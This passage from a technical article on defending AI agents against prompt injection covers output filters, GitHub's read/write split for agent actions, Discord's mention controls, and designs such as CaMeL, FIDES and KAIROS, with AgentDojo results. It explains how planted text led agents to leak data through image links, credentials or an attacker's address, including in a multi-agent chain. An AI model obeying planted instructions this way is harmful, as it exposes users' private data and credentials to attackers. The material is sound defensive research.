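The first guarantees the second only if P(x) ⊆ Q(x) for every text x that the filter lets through, meaning that the filter recognises every action the destination would take. If it recognises too many, users lose some harmless formatting, but an attacker may be able to use any action it misses. EchoLeak used a form of link that Microsoft's filter had overlooked.

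A filter has to match the command rules of every program that reads the text. GitHub's filter escapes a slash command only at the start of a comment, which matches the rule in GitHub's agent tooling. GitLab also accepts quick actions later in the text, as long as each is on its own line. Third-party bots on GitHub have their own rules too. The OpenJDK bot that answered "/Erik" was responding to text at the end of a comment.

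An agent's text can also end up in places its author doesn't expect. Escape's examples include link previews in Slack, email templates and exported PDFs. It notes that each step has a different filter and that usually nobody is responsible for all of them, and it recommends treating every such place like a public comment box.

Filters can also damage legitimate text. GitHub's filter used to corrupt code samples such as `VBuffer<float32>` because it treated the angle brackets as HTML. In another reported fault, it altered links inside suggestion blocks, which look like code blocks but have contents that users can insert into the project with one click. Accepting such a suggestion would have added the filter's changes to the code.

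Neither simple rule works for the suggestion block. Cleaning the block can corrupt the code, while leaving it alone treats it as inert even though GitHub will turn it into a change to a file. The best answer is probably to leave the text intact and rely on the person who clicks the button to check the contents, which no escaping rule could do.

### How one filter drifts

A correct filter can stop working correctly when someone changes the destination, the filter, or only one copy of the filter. GitHub Agentic Workflows has had at least two cleaning routines, one of which also handles mentions, and the developers had to correct both to stop the damage to code samples. In February 2026, they had to add protection against invisible and look-alike characters to three separate functions. If they had missed one, some text would have gone through the old rules, and the published comment would not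 have shown it.

The current documentation also differs from the May specification. In the specification, a workflow with no list of permitted domains has no domain filtering, but in the documentation, the filter permits only GitHub's domains by default. The specification allows unencrypted web addresses, while the documentation describes the filter as "HTTPS only".

The specification and the older documentation define the setting `allowed-github-references` differently. In the specification, it limits which projects an agent may write to, and an empty list adds no restriction. In the older documentation, it controls which issue numbers stay active in the text, and an empty list disables all of them. A developer who read only one of these could easily set it incorrectly.

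Some of these differences may only be errors in a draft, and the software itself may behave consistently. But GitHub's public specification for its filter is unusually thorough, with examples and tests, and it still describes the same process in several incompatible ways. Companies that publish only a paragraph about their filters, or nothing, probably have the same problem, but outsiders can't see it.

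### Removing a feature or recognising its misuse

Filters are still worth having. A team can start escaping output with backslashes today, with little effort and without waiting for GitHub or Slack to redesign anything. Most platforms in use today read commands from ordinary text and will keep doing so for years. Filters also prevent accidents, where no attacker is trying to get around them, such as an agent notifying a stranger whose username happens to match a word after an at-sign.

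Filters that remove a feature may last longer than filters that try to recognise bad uses of it. For example, software can reliably block every image in a reply, but deciding whether a particular image is malicious is much harder.

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes the same difficulty with text that agents read. Maintainers have to keep deciding how strictly they can filter content before false alarms make the system unusable. GitHub Next therefore added a filter based on who wrote the content and whether a maintainer has approved it, rather than on its wording.

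The published cases mostly support the idea:

| Product and date | Defence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2023 | Checked each image address | The check still let some data through |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Allowed images from Google's domains | Researchers received data through an allowed domain |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, 2024 | Blocked images from untrusted domains | CamoLeak used GitHub's own image proxy |
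| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 and 2026 | Filtered links and images, and limited domains | EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak used allowed services |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, August 2025 | Stopped displaying images | No known image leak since |
| GitHub Actions, November 2020 | Disabled two printed commands | The route is closed unless someone re-enables them |

GitHub Copilot Chat is the best comparison because both filters were used on the same product. Limiting images to trusted domains failed within about a year, while displaying no images has lasted about sixteen months so far.

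That is only one product, though, and researchers may have had little reason to test a chat window that no longer displays images. Several of the failures in the table also involved an allowlist, which doesn't try to recognise malicious requests and fails when a permitted service forwards requests or hosts things for outsiders. A short allowlist of domains that do neither could be nearly as safe as displaying no images.

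Removing images from model output blocks only one way of leaking data. Two of the three ReLeak routes needed no image, and neither did the main leak in Atlassian's Rovo. The Comment and Control attacks leaked credentials as ordinary text, with no special syntax for a filter to remove.

The claim holds for a particular feature in a particular period, but it is weaker for the whole product. It also depends on users not missing the feature. Copilot Chat's users lost little, but an agent that maintains a project is much less useful if its changes can't close the issues they fix. GitHub presumably offers the option to reactivate closing keywords because someone asked for it.

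## Separate channels for commands: designs and experiments

A structured channel removes the filter's most difficult task, because the receiving program never searches free text for commands. The model submits a typed request, with one field for the action and others for its target and details. An ordinary program checks the request against a policy before carrying it out.

If the picnic reply arrived this way, `/label ~social` in the message would be harmless text. The label would change only if the model also sent a labelling request and the policy let this agent change labels.

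None of this makes the model harder to fool, and a hijacked model can send a typed request as easily as it can write a slash command. But the developer now has a complete list of the requests the model can make and one place to check them.

### Discord's list of permitted mentions

Discord's separate list of permitted mentions is a simple version of this in everyday use. An app sends the list in a field called `allowed_mentions`. Here the list is empty:

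```
{
  "content": "@everyone The picnic is on Friday.",
  "allowed_mentions": {"parse": []}
}
```

Readers still see "@everyone", but Discord sends no notifications. The app can instead list up to 100 user IDs.

The field can't notify anyone by itself. Discord also requires the mention to appear in the text, so that nobody gets a notification without a visible reason, and it checks the bot's permissions. Discord therefore still searches the text for mentions, but a mention that the app hasn't approved notifies no one.

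An app can lose this protection in two ways. If it leaves the field out of a regular message, Discord processes every kind of mention, including "@everyone" if the bot has permission to use it. The app's own code also has to fill in the list, because if the model writes the whole request, a planted instruction could make the model add people to the list as well as mention them in the text.

### GitHub's split between reading and writing

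GitHub Agentic Workflows apply the same idea to almost everything an agent might change on GitHub. The text filter described earlier is a late step in this process.

To change something, the read-only agent calls a tool on a small server that runs beside it. The server checks the call against a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types, and adds it to a file as one JSON object per line. A simplified file might look like this:

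```
{"type": "create_issue", "title": "Map link is broken", "body": "The link in the picnic guide leads nowhere."}
{"type": "add_comment", "issue": 12, "body": "I have opened an issue about the map."}
```

Nothing has changed on GitHub yet, because the server can't use GitHub's interface for making changes. After the agent exits, a second job with write permission and no direct contact with the agent downloads the file.

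The second job checks that the workflow's author allowed each type of request and that the agent hasn't exceeded its limits, such as three pull requests per run. It also checks the target project and cleans the text, then makes the change. GitHub's specification requires the job to reject an invalid request instead of carrying out part of it. The job should have no more permission than it needs, so a job that only creates issues can't change pull requests.

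Holding back the changes makes some work awkward. The agent can't know the number of an issue that doesn't exist yet, so it uses a temporary ID that the second job later replaces with the real number. It also can't make a change, look at the result and decide what to do next within the same run.

The credential thefts in PromptPwnd and Comment and Control worked because the agents could reach valuable keys. GitHub keeps the key for the AI model in a separate proxy and the credentials for tools in a separate gateway, both outside the agent's container, so a hijacked agent can't post them.

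### What a hijacked agent can still do

GitHub designed the system assuming that attackers will sometimes control the agent. Such an agent can still make any permitted request, up to its limit. If the workflow allows one comment, the attacker may be able to post one comment under the bot's name. That comment could give a contributor dangerous advice or dismiss a real security report. In its specification, GitHub accepts this risk and suggests monitoring and periodic review.

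The agent can also repeat what it has read. GitHub's scan for strings that look like credentials would miss a confidential product plan. According to GitHub Next, the system tracks data from private projects but doesn't yet stop it from reaching unauthorised places. An agent that can read a private project and comment on a public one could therefore leak private data through a valid request. DelegateGuard's remaining leaks happened similarly, through review comments that the agent was supposed to write.

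The workflow's author can reduce this risk by limiting which projects and whose text the agent reads. A code review agent may need only changes that maintainers have already merged, in which case a stranger's comment never reaches it. But an agent that sorts incoming issues has to read strangers' text.

### What a strict schema guarantees

A schema can limit values as well as field names. For an agent that labels issues, it might say:

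```
action: "add_label"
issue:  a whole number
label:  "bug", "question" or "social"
```

A program can check the model's output against the schema and reject anything that doesn't fit. It can also use constrained decoding, which prevents the model from writing invalid output in the first place. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest. If x is the text so far and V(x) is the set of tokens that can validly follow it, the new probability of a token t in V(x) is

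p′(t | x) = p(t | x) / Σ p(u | x), summing over every u in V(x)

and every other token has probability zero. The model then can't request the action "delete_project", however persuasive the planted text is. (The output can still be incomplete if it reaches a length limit.)

This guarantees that the request has the right form, but not that anybody wanted it. The model can still label a serious bug "social" or choose the wrong issue number.

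Narrow types still limit the damage. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice from a short list only a few, while a string can carry any amount. A policy could therefore let an agent act on a yes-or-no answer taken from a stranger's email, but not on a sentence from it.

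The answer may still be wrong. If an agent asks whether an email contains a meeting request, a deceptive email can produce a false "yes", and the agent may add an unwanted meeting to the calendar.

A policy check also helps only if the program that checks a request parses it the same way as the program that runs it. In *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) found that 43 of 55 pairs of deployed parsers read some unusual tool calls differently. They removed the problem by parsing each call once and passing on the parsed object.

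### Three actions, as text and as typed requests

In this table, the typed request to close an issue is generic, and a separate job like GitHub's handles it. The other two use Discord's fields.

| Action | How the model asks | What parses it | Authority checked | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an issue | Text: `/close` in a GitLab comment | GitLab's server | The role of the account that saves the comment | A planted or quoted command closes the issue |
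| Close an issue | Typed: a close request with an issue number | The job with write permission | The workflow's policy and the job's token | The model chooses the wrong issue |
| Notify a person | Text: `@alex` in a GitHub comment | GitHub's server | The right to comment | A stray at-sign notifies a stranger |
| Notify a person | Typed: Alex's ID in `allowed_mentions`, plus the mention | Discord's server | The app's list and the bot's permissions | The app puts the wrong person on the list |
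| Show a picture | Text: a Markdown image | The chat window, then the browser | None, unless the page limits image addresses | The address carries private text to a stranger |
| Show a picture | Typed: the image field of a Discord message | Discord's server | The bot's right to post | The address can still carry private text |

The typed request helps most with closing issues. Mentioning `/close` in a manual can no longer close anything, and a policy can catch the remaining mistake, for example by letting the agent close only issues it opened.

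A separate channel helps least with pictures. Discord's image field accepts any ordinary web address, so if the model fills it in, the address can contain a password, just as it can in Markdown. It would be safer for the model to choose from pictures the app already has and for the app to supply the address. The field also accepts files attached to the message, so an app could accept only those.

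### Free text inside typed requests

The request to add a comment has the same gap. Its type and issue number are easy to check, but its body is a string that can contain anything the model writes. GitHub searches that string for mentions and images when it receives the comment, and other bots may search it for slash commands. The second job could approve a valid request to comment on issue 12, and the comment could still notify a stranger. GitHub's design therefore needs a text filter as well as typed requests.

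A comment body would be as safe as a value in a parameterised query if the destination could accept it as plain text. Discord can do this for mentions, since an empty list of allowed mentions turns them all off. The next best option is to reject a body that contains a quick action, as GitLab's comment tool for agents does.

Developers can also avoid free text where they don't need it. If an agent only has to report that it has labelled an issue, the developer's program can write the sentence and take only the label from the model. That won't work for a code review, because the developer is using the model to write the text.

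### The two-model pattern

Typed requests don't stop planted text from influencing what the model asks for. Several research designs try to prevent this influence by using one model to choose the actions and another to read strangers' text.

The idea comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

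1. The privileged model asks for the latest email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so instructions in the email can't reach it. The quarantined model may follow those instructions, but the worst it can do is write a bad summary. The only output the controller can show the privileged model is an answer from a fixed set, such as a category, and the controller checks that answer first.

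Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model ruins the protection. A misleading summary could also persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address. The document then goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

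### How CaMeL tracks a value

CaMeL is DeepMind's answer to this flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For a reminder to Bob, whose address is in the last email, a simplified program might be:

```
email = get_last_email()
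address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body="The picnic is on Friday.")
```

The model writes this program before anything has read the email, so planted text can't add a step. CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from:

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | A message that an outsider may have written | No |
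| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `email` | No, because `email` isn't |
| The body | The user's request | Yes |

The type `EmailAddress` guarantees that the quarantined model returns something in the form of an email address, but the attacker's address has that form too. Before sending the message, the interpreter therefore uses the record of origins to check a policy that the recipient must be trusted. If the address is already trusted under the user's policies, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user for approval.

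These records, which CaMeL calls capabilities, also specify who may read a value, so a policy can stop a private document from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Somebody has to write and maintain these policies, and the more often the policies require approval, the more likely users are to click "yes" without reading. Willison quotes DeepMind's researchers as acknowledging both problems, but still considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on adding more AI.

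### FIDES

Microsoft's design, FIDES, chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes its whole program at the start. When a tool returns a result, FIDES shows the planning model the trusted parts and hides the untrusted parts in variables. The model can open a variable, but from then on the conversation counts as untrusted and the policy blocks risky tools.

Every value has two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. If an agent combines documents x and y, only people who may read both can read the result:

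readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cat may read the first document and Ben, Cat and Dan may read the second, only Ben and Cat may receive a summary of both. The summary counts as untrusted if either document does.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack systems. Some of the data in these systems contains planted instructions. They used GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs. The middle columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

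| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both kinds of agent. Hiding untrusted text in variables raised average task completion from about 42% to 50%. The undefended agent averaged 84%, so users would still notice a large difference.

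The policy is meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as reading a file and following its payment instructions. Others failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The result of zero successful attacks calls for some caution, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The labels FIDES relied on therefore already identified every place an attack would appear. They also excluded a few attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, after checking them by hand. The test didn't include the restricted yes-or-no answers, so it didn't measure how well those work.

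### CaMeL in other researchers' tests

Developers of newer defences have compared them with CaMeL on AgentDojo. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut attack success from 30.7% to zero and task completion from 63.5% to 30.0%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

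Both papers promoted a rival design, and researchers usually spend more time tuning their own system than the one they compare it with. Still, the two tests gave very similar results, and the main finding is the same as for FIDES.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effects of CaMeL's plan and its policy checks. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models, CaMeL without policy checks let a few attacks through. With the checks on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as without them.

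In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to block the attack. Only the other 47 really tested data tracking. A system with a weak policy can therefore still get a high overall score on AgentDojo.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking too. For example, it can miss information that leaks through a branch the program didn't take. They built an agent on a small programming language and used the proof checker Lean to prove that the language's tracking meets a formal definition of soundness. Programs in the language can explicitly declare a piece of untrusted data acceptable, and a reviewer can find every place where this happens.

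Their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. As in the plumber's invoice example, tracking where the payment details came from can't show that they are wrong.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

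Many products now divide work among several agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

In their example, one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the first two agents correctly treated the instruction as untrusted data. The coordinator then put a summary of the applications into a sentence asking the third agent to send it to a colleague, Julie. The third agent took the whole sentence, including the summary, as its user's instruction and sent the applicants' details to both Julie and the attacker.

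The coordinator had mixed a command and data in one string, so control between the two agents was in-band again, even though each agent used a structured channel internally. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. If agents can freely pass results to one another and any tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change another agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL, a proposed remedy, gives each request between agents an instruction field and a data field. The interpreter rejects the instruction if any part of it depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

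Tests of the designs used a version of AgentDojo with several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The undefended average comes mostly from two older models, GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 24.6%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, so this benchmark can't show whether the design would help it. An attacker who adapts to the model might succeed where these fixed attacks failed.

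The drop in task completion also depended on the model. On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. These tests used no policies on where data could go, so a real deployment that needed them would probably see a larger drop.

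### Work that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request. It suits debugging much less well, because a programmer often can't know the second step before seeing the result of the first. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on less predictable tasks than AgentDojo's, and every defended agent built on GPT-4o completed far fewer of them than the undefended agent.

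*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. It has the model plan for different things that might appear. Planted content can't add a new branch to the plan, but it can steer the agent into an existing one, as a fake cookie notice did in one test.

Other designs check the program before it runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about the order of steps, such as requiring confirmation before a high-impact action. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses Scala's type system to stop code that handles secret data from sending it anywhere. This lets agents write more varied programs than CaMeL's restricted Python allows.

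Programming agents also show a limit of typed requests. An agent can write a script and ask the harness to run it. That single valid tool call may produce hundreds of actions, but a check on the call covers only the request to run the script.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) checks the effects of an agent's actions. The system runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and monitors every file change and network request that crosses the machine's boundary, whether it came from a tool call or a script. A policy allows some effects and refuses others. If the policy does neither, KAIROS holds the effect back while the agent continues working on a private copy.

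Waiting can reveal an action's purpose. Suppose an agent is following a guide that includes a step to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a change to the code. Many legitimate guides include this step, so refusing would often be wrong. KAIROS holds the script back and lets the agent continue. If the script later tries to send out a private key, KAIROS blocks the request and can then discard the script.

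On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent (85.1% against 82.7%). By default, another language model decides what happens to the effects KAIROS holds back, and planted text might fool that model too. A stricter version that refused everything the policy couldn't approve stopped no more attacks, within the normal variation between runs, and completed only 42.7% of the tasks.
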